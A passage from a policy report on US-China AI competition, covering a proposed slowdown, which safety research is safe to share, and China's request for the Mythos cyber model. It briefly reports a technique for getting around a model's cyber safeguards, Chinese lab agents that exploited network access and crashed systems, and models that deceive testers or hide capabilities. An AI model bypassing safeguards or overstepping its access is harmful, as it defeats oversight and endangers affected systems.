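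Amodei largely concedes the point. By Kumari's account, he would accept only agreements with strong verification, or ones limited enough that cheating would not give either side an existential military advantage. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the government to speed up work on technology that would let distrustful countries check each other's AI development. Until that technology exists, Sacks is probably right about any broad agreement to slow down. His objection does not apply to the first two steps, which involve no promise from China, although they would still use up some of the American lead.

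### Would the plan keep China behind?

An example with invented speeds shows how much depends on who slows down. Suppose American labs are eight months ahead, where a month means the amount of progress made in one month at today's pace.

| What happens for a year | American progress | Chinese progress | American lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | 12 months | 12 months | 8 months |
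| Only American labs slow, to half speed | 6 months | 12 months | 2 months |
| Both slow to half speed | 6 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| American labs slow to half speed, and chip restrictions hold Chinese labs to a quarter | 6 months | 3 months | 11 months |

A mutual slowdown keeps the ranking the same and makes the gap last longer, because Chinese labs at half speed need 16 months to reach where American labs are today. Amodei's plan is closest to the last row, since he expects the restrictions to widen the American lead, which is worse from Beijing's point of view than an unchanged ranking.

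The slowdown itself is not containment, because Amodei names specific dangers and the limits would fall on American companies first. The chip restrictions are different, because they seek a lead "as large as possible" and set no point at which it would be large enough. They also predate the slowdown proposal. Amodei wrote in June that Anthropic and other safety advocates had been promoting export controls while more direct regulation was out of reach.

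Anthropic goes further in its *2028* paper, where it hopes for a future in which Chinese AI companies do not compete for customers outside a narrow group of autocracies. It wants American exports to deny them a foothold abroad. Anthropic has a security reason, since it expects the leading suppliers to shape the rules for AI. But keeping Chinese companies out of most of the world's markets goes well beyond blocking a specific danger. The Global Times was therefore mostly right about Anthropic's policy towards Chinese AI, but wrong to treat the safety proposal as a disguise for it.

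Anthropic also stands to profit from that policy. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that it competes with Chinese open models, and Kumari cites an estimate that some of these can handle about 75 per cent of engineering tasks at a fifth of the cost of American ones. The company had already submitted a confidential draft of its share-offering documents, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Slowing down would hurt Anthropic's business, while restricting Chinese rivals would not, so its commercial interest is a better reason to doubt the proposed restrictions than the proposed slowdown. Chinese companies have an equally obvious interest in rejecting any limit that would stop them from catching up.

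China could still gain from a mutual limit. A swarm that took over the internet would damage Chinese companies too, no matter who built it. And if AI systems increasingly build their own successors, the country with the best systems and the most chips may widen its lead. Agreeing to limit recursive self-improvement might then keep China eight months behind rather than two years. This second argument would persuade Chinese officials only if they believed the acceleration was real, which many of them doubt.

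### Could the leader go first?

*America First*, a newsletter essay, asks whether the United States could slow AI progress on its own, since no other country can currently produce a frontier model. It could for a while, because China would need time to catch up. One way would be to cap how capable models can be, rather than how fast labs can advance. Any lab that reached the cap would have to stop until its models passed agreed safety tests. American labs would reach it first and wait, while Chinese labs could continue until they reached it too. Washington would not need a Chinese promise at first, and the two governments would have some months to work out how to verify one.

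The rule would be equal on paper and would bind the leader first, which is roughly what Chinese critics have asked for. If the tests took long enough, the United States would lose its lead. An official who worries about relative gains would hate the rule, and Amodei would presumably object because he does not want American companies to slow down so much that they lose their lead.

*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post written before the summit, proposes a negotiated limit on new data centres, measured in gigawatts of electricity. Large data centres are hard to hide, which would help with verification. Who benefited would depend on how the limit was set. For example, if the United States had a hypothetical 40 gigawatts and China had 10, letting each add 10 would reduce the American advantage from 4:1 to 2.5:1, while letting each grow by 25 per cent would leave it at 4:1.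 Even the first formula would favour the United States more than it appears to, because American chips do more calculation with the same electricity.

Amodei has since outlined legislation to bind American companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require embedded evaluators and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. This would partly meet the Chinese demand that American safety rules bind American companies. But he still wants Washington to seek China's cooperation while "holding the line on export controls", so Beijing's main objection remains.

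## Which safety research helps a rival build stronger AI

Amodei wants to use the extra year or two for safety research. If American and Chinese researchers shared some of that work, both countries might become safer sooner. But some safety research is dual use, so American officials would want to know which kinds they could share without strengthening Chinese AI.

### Four areas of research and four risks

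Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas in which rivals have begun to cooperate or experts have urged them to. For each area, they consider four ways cooperation could go wrong and rate each risk by argument rather than measurement. Their ratings range from "minimal" to "moderate".

Joint safety research might make AI more powerful everywhere, or it might help the rival in particular, which will worry the leading country more. It could also expose sensitive information unrelated to AI, such as how a country protects its power grid. And a partner could use the project to do damage, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software.

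| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Advances the rival's AI | Exposes sensitive information | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

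Protocols are written procedures, such as rules for reporting an accident or for deciding that a model is too dangerous to release. They are the safest to share because they mostly record what both sides already know. The main danger is that a country will push for standards that favour its own companies.

Verification, which means checking a claim about an AI system, reveals less than an open-ended investigation because the checker only has to confirm what the other side has already stated. Finding out what data a company used to train a model could expose a trade secret, but confirming that it used a dataset both sides have already seen need not. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. A partner might still hide a way to fake compliance in the verification code. Publishing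 the code and paying outsiders to find flaws in it would make that harder.

This favourable rating is for research on verification methods. Using the methods is riskier, because an inspector who visits a data centre to count chips may also learn how the owner guards the building. Scientists from both countries could safely design an inspection that neither government would yet allow, so the rating is compatible with Sacks's doubts about verifying a slowdown.

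Infrastructure covers the computers and software that researchers use for safety experiments. A shared computing cluster is risky because a partner could use it to train a model for hacking, although the other partners would have some chance of noticing. Shared software for running tests is much less risky, and Britain's AI Security Institute already publishes one such package, Inspect.

Evaluations are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. A good test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon requires specialist knowledge of such weapons, unlike a test for false or biased statements. Differences among evaluations may therefore matter more than differences between areas of safety research.

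Bucknall and colleagues do not advise rivals to avoid cooperating on evaluations and infrastructure altogether. All 22 researchers listed Western affiliations, and Chinese experts might have rated the risks differently. The researchers also did not study the benefits of cooperation, which limits how useful the ranking is to a government. Some research is safe to share only because it doesn't achieve much. Sheehan thinks shared approaches to testing for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or escaping human control, could be among the most valuable results of talks with China, even though such testing is one of the riskier areas to share.

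### How safety work leaks capability

RAND gives three examples of safety research that could help a rival build stronger AI, and the leak works differently in each.

The first example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose the better of two answers from a model. Developers use these choices to train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. The same process teaches a model to refuse to help someone poison another person and to follow complicated instructions, so a lab that adopts RLHF for safety also gets a more useful product.

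But RLHF is no longer a secret. When Bucknall and colleagues mention its effect on capability, they cite a 2023 paper from Peking University on Safe RLHF, a variant that trains separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. An American who explained the basic method to a Chinese lab today would tell it nothing new.

The second example is a test of a model's ability to carry out cyber-attacks. It usually has a set of tasks and an automatic check of whether each attack worked. A developer can let its model attempt every task thousands of times, keep the attempts that pass the check, and train the model on them. The check is especially valuable because experts would otherwise have to judge the attempts.

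Testers can also give away their techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers have since built that instruction into their products. A country could avoid most of this leakage by running the test itself and reporting only the score. Bucknall and colleagues also mention early trials of secure computing systems that keep the test questions private.

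RAND's third example is mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour. One purpose is to give evidence that a model is safe enough to use. But once researchers understand what a component does, engineers may be able to design a more efficient one that does the same job. RAND reports a few cases in which this made systems more efficient but no safer. One probable case began in 2022, when Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", parts of a language model that detect a repeated pattern and predict that it will continue. Later that year, a Stanford-led team used the same ability as a benchmark while designing a faster alternative to the standard type of language model.

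A leak of this kind would help China more than the United States, because an efficient design is most useful to a lab that is short of chips. It could undo part of what the export controls achieve, and it is hard to prevent because nobody knows in advance which discovery will suggest a better design. But Chinese engineers could read about induction heads as soon as engineers at Stanford could, so keeping interpretability out of official talks would accomplish little while American labs publish so much of it.

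### Weighing an accident against the lead

Sheehan's example of a method that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable sounds like an easy decision. Whether it really is depends on how likely an accident is and how much the United States cares about staying ahead. Sharing is worthwhile for the United States if

Δp × C > Δk × w

where Δp is the fall in the yearly chance that a Chinese AI accident harms the United States, C is what that accident would cost, Δk is the gain in Chinese capability in per cent, and w is what the United States would pay each year to prevent a gain of 1 per cent.

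All the figures in this example are invented, including Sheehan's 25 per cent and 2 per cent. Suppose the yearly chance of an accident is 1 per cent and an accident would cost the United States $1 trillion. If "25 per cent safer" means a quarter fewer accidents, the chance falls to 0.75 per cent, which is worth $2.5 billion a year. If w, the cost to the United States of each 1 per cent gain in Chinese capability, is $1 billion, the 2 per cent gain costs $2 billion. Sharing then has a net benefit of $0.5 billion.

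| Assumption | Benefit of fewer accidents | Cost of China's gain | Share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $2.5 billion | $2 billion | Yes |
| The United States would pay $2 billion to prevent each 1 per cent | $2.5 billion | $4 billion | No |
| The yearly chance of an accident is 4 per cent | $10 billion | $2 billion | Yes |
| The method is new to American labs too, and they gain just as much | $2.5 billion | None | Yes |
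| Chinese organisations use AI 20 per cent more because it is safer | $1 billion | $2 billion | No |

The weight on relative position, w, is the assumption that most easily reverses the answer. With the original accident figures, sharing stops being worthwhile once w passes $1.25 billion. The chance and cost of an accident are uncertain too, but experts can debate them using evidence from tests and past incidents, while the weight is mostly a political judgement. An official who believes that the leader in AI will dominate the world will set it so high that almost no safety method is worth sharing. Such a high weight is hard to reconcile with approving more than 400,000 H200 chips for three Chinese companies.

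The common argument that a rival would soon discover a method anyway is a weaker reason to share it than it seems. If Chinese researchers would discover the method themselves in six months, sharing it now would give China only six months of extra capability, but also only six months of extra safety. The harm and the benefit of sharing shrink together, so whichever was larger stays larger. The argument favors sharing only if China would have found the capability before the safety, because sharing would then mostly add safety.

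The last row of the table is the most troubling because sharing the method is a mistake even though it makes each use of AI safer. RAND puts this objection as a concern that "seatbelts and brakes" could help Chinese organisations drive faster. American officials had a similar worry about coded locks for Pakistan's nuclear weapons. A more reliable model is more likely to be used to run a power grid or guide a weapon, where failure could do more harm and success could make China a stronger military rival. If each use carries a quarter less risk, a one-third increase in use cancels the safety gain. In the original example, an increase of only about 7 per cent is enough to make sharing a mistake.

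This objection assumes that fear of accidents is holding Chinese organisations back, which doesn't seem true of most commercial AI. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found no safety disclosure for 813 of them, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies may have tested the models privately, but they don't seem to be waiting for better safety methods before launching.

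Armed forces, by contrast, have good reason to reject an autonomous weapon that might attack the wrong ship, and might accept it once it became a little more reliable. The objection to sharing is therefore much stronger for methods that make military systems reliable. It has little force for tests of dangerous abilities, because a test that finds a problem gives a developer a reason to delay.

### Which subjects do both countries care about?

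Offering China research on a risk that its officials do not recognise would be pointless. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for subjects that already concern both countries. They collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, technical standards and company papers. Bilingual researchers read the originals line by line and sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy discussed. Two of them then separately rated the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and settled their disagreements by discussion.

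| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; systems that fail in unusual conditions or that nobody can explain | Model evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing; watermarks |
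| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; liability; controls on inputs; pilot schemes |

The strongest agreement is on fairly uncontroversial subjects, such as the need for AI to be reliable. On dangerous capabilities, China and the United States sometimes used similar words for different worries. One Chinese state think tank tested models for information about hazardous chemicals but classed it as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. The Americans asked how much a model would add to what a would-be weapon maker could already find online. A 2024 draft of a Chinese safety standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft removed the reference.

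Cybersecurity looks more promising. Both countries want to prevent the theft of model weights and to use AI to protect computer systems. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could work together on general standards for securing weights, provided that each keeps its own security arrangements confidential. American policymakers would still be cautious about broader cyber cooperation, since the American documents include an explicit concern about helping rivals develop cyber capabilities.

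The study also reflects policy as of early 2024. Much of the American evidence comes from President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked. Chinese policy has changed as well. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from a Beijing safety organisation, reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-assisted biology as risks. The latest version of China's safety framework also warns of models that deceive their testers or hide what they can do. Officials who repeated the exercise today would probably find more Chinese interest in dangerous capabilities, and could no longer assume that the American positions still hold.

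### Would the knowledge flow only one way?

China has long had AI knowledge to offer the United States, so there is less reason to fear transfer than if all the knowledge were American. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing introduced "deep residual nets", a way of connecting the layers of a neural network that made much deeper networks practical. Most language models still use a version of the idea. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China has also been the leading foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although Americans write most of their safety papers without any foreign co-author.

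Chinese safety research has grown quickly. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on the safety of frontier models, and named 11 research groups behind a large share of them. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that the 2026 edition counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, and identified 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities.

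By 2025 Chinese researchers were also studying mechanistic interpretability, deception by AI systems and the control of AI more capable than people, subjects they had largely neglected before, according to ZDNet Korea's *말로만 끝내지 않는 中…AI 안전 논문 폭증에 연구그룹 '3배' 늘었다*. This makes RAND's third leak a little less worrying, because Chinese interpretability researchers may find the more efficient designs for themselves. American labs could also learn from the Chinese research.

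A count of papers does not measure their quality, and other evidence suggests that Chinese safety work is still limited. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* estimates that Western donors spend between $250 million and $600 million a year on AI safety, while independent groups in China have "basically no money". The Chinese state instead supports much of the work through institutions that also have other responsibilities. Shanghai AI Lab, which contributes to about one in ten Chinese papers on frontier safety, also builds its own models. A safety discovery shared with such a lab could easily reach the people there who work on capability.

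Companies lag behind the universities in publishing safety results. Concordia AI's 2025 report found that three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published specific safety results, none of which covered chemical and biological weapons or loss of control. According to The Korea Times, the 2026 report found that five of ten leading developers had published safety results with at least one model release in the past year. SemiAnalysis counted by model and found safety results for 31 of 857 releases. That share is much lower because a company that published results for one model may have released dozens more without any.

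Chinese labs mostly treat safety as obeying the rules, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of conversations around an AI conference in Shanghai. Some interviewees said American chip limits leave labs with less computing power for tests. That may be partly true, but a company doesn't need more chips to publish the tests it has already run.

The United States would probably give more than it received on technical safety, though the imbalance is shrinking. China could well contribute more on procedures. Sheehan points out that China has spent four years building a system for registering and testing models without drastically slowing its companies down. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a more recent 90-page report on AI agents from a major Chinese standards body, which covers 11 threats and proposes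 eight new standards. American regulators could use such work without adopting China's censorship.

Scientists from both countries are already setting research priorities together. *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a report on AI safety research, lists 14 steering committee members (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). Five come from Chinese organisations, including Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Lab. An agreed list of open problems gives neither side much help in building stronger AI, but it helps each see what the other considers unsolved.

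### China's own secrets

China also has secrets to protect. Chen Yixin, the security official whose essay appeared the same weekend as Amodei's, named six risks from AI, including its use by foreign intelligence services to extract sensitive data, according to Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект*. In July 2026 the Trivium China Podcast discussed reports that China's commerce ministry was talking to companies about limiting the transfer of training data and model weights abroad. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* could not tell whether such ideas came from concern about safety or about losing know-how. By late October China had new export controls on AI, although Concordia AI did not expect them to end the release of open-weight models.

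A full set of test results would show an attacker which tricks get past a model's safeguards, and accident reports might disclose which banks or ministries use the model. Verification could be even more sensitive, since an inspector counting the chips in a Chinese data centre might find smuggled ones. Chinese experts might therefore rate the risk of exposure from verification higher than Bucknall and colleagues do.

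Software flaws are particularly sensitive safety data because anyone who learns of a flaw before it is fixed can exploit it. The Chinese company Z.ai used to keep a public list of flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found, which it said were all publicly known already. According to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Z.ai has since taken the list down and says it will publish future findings through state databases. If a list of already public flaws can end up under state control, Chinese officials are unlikely to share unpublished ones with Washington.

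The same may be true of accidents. Chinese rules require companies to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities but not to the public. American companies have no general federal duty to tell the public either, though OpenAI and Anthropic have recently disclosed several incidents. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, technology analyst Kendra Schaefer says she expects China to withhold information after a major AI incident, as it did with COVID-19.

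American critics mostly worry about giving away methods, whereas Chinese officials seem to have more reason to worry about giving away results. Secrecy about results matters less for open-weight models, because American testers can download and measure them without Beijing's help. But they cannot learn from the download what went wrong inside a Chinese lab before the release. Colville found that some Chinese labs' technical papers describe such failures, including agents that exploited their network access and crashed internal systems. A joint study could start with those published cases without either country revealing more secrets.

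## China's request for access to the Mythos model

Chinese officials may not want to share what they know about software flaws, but in the spring of 2026 they had good reason to want the best tool for finding them, Claude Mythos, the American model that helped to restart the government talks. In April a representative of a Chinese think tank asked its maker, Anthropic, to let China use it, and Anthropic refused. Mythos already worked and other organisations were using it, so it is possible to estimate what China lost through the refusal. It is hard to say what the Soviets would have gained from the shield Reagan offered Gorbachev, because nobody had built it.

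### How one skill can repair and attack

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first version of this general-purpose model, on 7 April. According to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, some of its skill in cybersecurity came from general improvements rather than deliberate training. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in a few weeks the model found thousands of flaws that the software's developers had missed, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

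Defenders and attackers both need to find a flaw and understand what an intruder could do with it. The defender then writes a correction, while the attacker writes a program that exploits the flaw. Mythos could do either. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, the technology analyst Kevin Xu argues that earlier models were already good at finding single bugs. He says Mythos added the ability to carry out a project of up to 50 steps on its own, which helps with both intrusion and repair.

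Defence takes longer because a fix protects people only once they install it. By June, Anthropic described checking, reporting and repairing flaws as the bottleneck. For many unrepaired flaws, it had published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that would let it prove later what it had found without revealing it now. Anyone who used Mythos before these flaws were fixed might find some of them too, in software that much of the world depends on.

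### Who could use Mythos

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. It set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start, beginning with 11 outside partners that included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. They could use the model to check their own programs and open-source ones. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which members would pay $25 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) and $125 per million output tokens. Members also agreed to share what they learned as far as they could.

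On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. New members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the first members had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* lists 14 of the countries, all on close terms with the United States, including Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that no Chinese institution took part.

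Anthropic estimated that, for most of its Glasswing partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on China's largest banks or power companies could easily affect that many. But in September 2025 Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its services, citing national security. RTÉ reported that an executive put the effect on revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. China's exclusion from Glasswing therefore followed from a policy that predated Mythos.

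### The request in Singapore

The Chinese request came during a meeting in Singapore organised by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The New York Times reported it on 12 May, and La Nación's *China quiso acceder al modelo de IA más avanzado de Anthropic* is a Spanish translation of the story. Many of the sessions were about domestic AI regulation, and participants were not allowed to attribute what they heard. Outside the formal sessions, the think tank's representative urged Anthropic officials to change the company's position and give Beijing access. Anthropic refused. It is unclear whether the representative proposed any conditions, or which Chinese organisations would have used the model.

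The news alarmed officials at the White House National Security Council. Some in the administration saw the request as another sign that Beijing would try every possible way to get access to the model. American officials told the newspaper that the Chinese government had almost certainly approved and directed the message.

That last point is an inference, and the officials gave no public evidence for it. The request was unofficial, and Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said he was not familiar with it. Still, the inference is plausible. Governments often use unofficial meetings to try out ideas they can later disown, and Chinese officials were also arguing that China needed access to such models to find flaws in its critical infrastructure. But a scholar who had read about Glasswing could easily have thought of that argument without instructions. A contributor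 to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* writes that Chinese officials also sought access, without success, though this may refer to the same conversation.

Even if Beijing did direct the request, the request is weak evidence that it would try every route to the model, because asking the owner in front of American think-tank scholars is about the most open approach available. China's intelligence services may well have been trying to steal Mythos at the same time, but we can learn little about that from the conversation in Singapore.

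The alarm could discourage participants in Track 2 meetings from asking questions, if one asked on the sidelines can reach the National Security Council and then the newspapers. Matt Sheehan, who organised the meeting, would not discuss the request, but he told The New York Times that American and Chinese experts had to keep talking about the risks of AI.

### The June order shut out allies too

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos that passes questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop every foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it turned off both models for everyone.

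The government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards that Amazon researchers had discovered. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) plays down the discovery, saying that in the demonstration the company reviewed, the technique uncovered only a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix what was wrong with it. If that is right, any honest programmer might make the same request, and a safeguard strict enough to block it would also block a lot of defensive work.

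Semafor reported that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the technique. Fortune (2026) relays this but adds that Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations with the company.

The order was legally risky. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order relied partly on a rule against exports that might help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The department had never used that rule to require a licence for every foreigner. It also treated use of a model over the internet as an export, although its published advice since 2009 had said that remote use of software was not an export. An American customer with employees in Canada sued over the order.

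Within two days, more than 100 security experts, led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, asked the government to withdraw the order. Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026) reports their warning that the order could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that such policies constrain defenders but not attackers.

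Ferren, a former Pentagon cyber strategist, makes a similar argument about time in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*. The White House had hoped that Americans could fix as many flaws as possible before adversaries had similar tools, and the order was using up that time. Ferren also wants allies to have the models, partly because American bases in countries such as Japan depend on local power and water. But he would still restrict China's access to advanced cyber capabilities, so his argument against the order doesn't support granting the Singapore request.

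The government eased its restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners" (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026) and exempted those partners' foreign employees. Fable 5 returned on 30 June, after Anthropic and the government reached an agreement (Hersman, *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, 2026). In mid-July, only approved users in the United States could use Mythos 5.

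Anthropic has since widened access again. In August it began using Mythos 5 in a product that scans customers' code, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders*. On 6 October the company opened an expanded programme that includes a newer model, Mythos 5.1. The programme has three levels of access, for which security teams can apply, and Anthropic said it would move Glasswing's members into one of them. A Chinese bank is very unlikely to qualify, because Anthropic bans Chinese-controlled companies.

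For two weeks, the June order treated a Canadian hospital and a Chinese ministry the same way, so it was too broad to be containment of China. China's position differed from Canada's mainly afterwards, when Washington and Anthropic restored access for others.

### China's complaint and its own plans

By August Chinese officials feared that the United States would use Mythos as a weapon against China, according to The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources. They also asked why Anthropic would not let China use the model for normal purposes. Officials were also preparing possible sanctions on American AI companies, in case Washington acted against Chinese ones.

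Calling Mythos a weapon was consistent with asking for it for everyday use, because an official who expected others to attack with the model would want to test his own systems with it. The fear had some basis. Former American officials told The New York Times that their serving colleagues hoped intelligence agencies could use Mythos to get into sensitive Chinese networks. Every flaw that a Chinese company repaired would make that harder, so the United States had an offensive reason to keep the model from China as well as a defensive one.

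Beijing said little in public, but Chinese scholars were more outspoken. *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026) makes the charge of containment. Li Yan, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, described Anthropic's selection of users as "an exclusive AI club" that shut out most countries to preserve America's lead, and concluded that China needed technology of its own. A Chinese magazine for company founders compared Glasswing to a protection racket, in which customers must pay Anthropic and pass a test of their values to get protection from Mythos. Yet ChinaTalk found that most Chinese technology writers took Anthropic's claims seriously, and Daniel Remler, the former State Department official, told the Los Angeles Times that many Chinese technologists were impressed "to the point of despair".

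Chinese companies were already working on substitutes. The security company 360 has been exploring using AI to find and exploit flaws, and its founder, Zhou Hongyi, expects whoever first builds the next generation of "offensive and defensive systems" to win. In July a co-founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu promised a model as good as Mythos by the end of the year. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, predicted one in February 2027.

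China may then ration its own model in much the same way. Its internet regulator has already made one company, MiniMax, add safeguards against writing malicious code. Yuyuan Tantian, the account linked to state television, proposed in late July that access to future models should depend on how powerful and risky they are. Sheehan expects a sudden jump in capability to produce something like a government-run Glasswing, in which ministries and critical infrastructure would get the model first, then companies, then everyone else. Xu thinks the main difference from Anthropic's program would be that an official agency, rather than the developer, would choose the members. If Beijing did this, American hospitals would be among those waiting for access, and Chinese officials would find it harder to call the American version illegitimate.

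### What exclusion did and did not deny China

China received some of the benefit of Glasswing anyway. When Linux's maintainers fix a flaw, they publish the fix for everyone, so people running servers in China can install it as easily as those in the United States. The flaws in OpenBSD, Linux and the video software that Anthropic described in April had already been fixed. Chinese users of American products also get fixes, as other customers do.

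| Software | Could a Glasswing member check it? | Does China get the repair? |
|---|---|---|
| Linux, web browsers and other programs used worldwide | Yes | Yes, once users update |
| American products sold in China | Yes, the maker could | Yes, through ordinary updates |
| Code that a Chinese bank or power company wrote for itself | No | No |
| Old versions that nobody updates | Sometimes | No, and a published repair can show attackers where the flaw was |

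Exclusion mainly denied China the chance to check software that only China uses. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests that Beijing may come to see its push for home-grown software as a greater source of weakness than American sanctions. A company that replaces a foreign program with a Chinese one no longer benefits when foreigners fix the original. The essay adds that large Chinese platforms, which must meet the government's surveillance demands, give intruders unusually many ways in.

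Partial repair may not be enough. Suppose a Chinese bank has 100 serious flaws, 60 in software used worldwide and 40 in its own code. If Glasswing's members find all 60 and the bank installs every update, it still has the other 40. The updates greatly improve its defense against an attacker who looks for well-known weaknesses, but they help much less against one with a model like Mythos, who can search the bank's own systems and may need only one or two flaws to get in.

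The harm from exclusion also depends on how long it lasted. Barry estimated in November that China's GLM-5.3 was roughly level with the closed models of April and May, which would mean Chinese defenders got something comparable to Mythos Preview about seven months after Glasswing began. The forecasts from July imply a gap of nine or ten months. Access in April would therefore have been a substantial transfer, saving China more than half a year in a field where the two countries spy on each other.

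### Was Anthropic right to refuse?

Anthropic had a strong reason to refuse in April, because it could control how a Chinese customer used the model but not what the customer did with the results. For example, a Chinese power company using Mythos to check its Linux servers might have found a flaw that American hospitals had too. The company could have reported the flaw to Linux's maintainers, but the Chinese state could instead have kept it for espionage, even if Anthropic then cut off the company's access.

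In November 2025, Anthropic had already accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using its models to run a largely automated espionage campaign. It also accuses Chinese developers of distilling its models, and access to Mythos would have made that easier. China would get many of the repairs anyway, so the United States could refuse the request and still share part of the benefit.

The same suspicion applies to the United States, whose government also collects software flaws for espionage and had access to Mythos. That gives China a reason to want the model, but it gives Americans no reason to supply it. A better argument for sharing is that insecure Chinese software can hurt people elsewhere. China dominates the manufacture of power inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid. If a Chinese manufacturer cannot check its code, it will export equipment containing the flaws it missed.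 Criminals who broke into a large Chinese bank could also do damage well beyond China.

The refusal was mostly not containment, since Anthropic named a specific danger and withheld Mythos Preview from nearly all Americans as well. Li's criticism fits Anthropic's wider policy better. The ban on Chinese-controlled companies covers every Claude model, including those too weak to pose much danger. Anthropic also said in its announcement of Glasswing that the new cyber capabilities are another reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead" in AI.

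*Before parity* suggests a narrower arrangement, in which Anthropic's engineers could check the code of a few important Chinese companies themselves, with a cap on how much they used the model. This might have avoided the worst risk, because engineers who looked only at code the companies had written would reveal few flaws in anyone else's software. But the companies would have to show that code to an American firm and trust it not to tell American intelligence what it found. Wu Xinbo, of Fudan University in Shanghai, told Bloomberg that the Chinese already worry about American AI companies passing customers' data to the government or the military. The arrangement would therefore be the safest for the United States but one of the hardest for China to accept. Beijing could reasonably have turned it down, for much the same reason that Pakistan distrusted American weapon locks.

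American politics would probably have prevented even a supervised check of one Chinese bank. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that Chinese institutions might find American models useful for defence, but they quote the industry analyst Paul Triolo's judgement that access is now "politically radioactive". That judgement was understandable by July, when they were writing. An informal question had alarmed the National Security Council, and the Commerce Department had cited foreign military intelligence as grounds for denying access even to Canadians. An official who approved the check would have had to explain why China deserved help from a model that most American companies still could not use.

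## The dispute over training on a rival's model outputs

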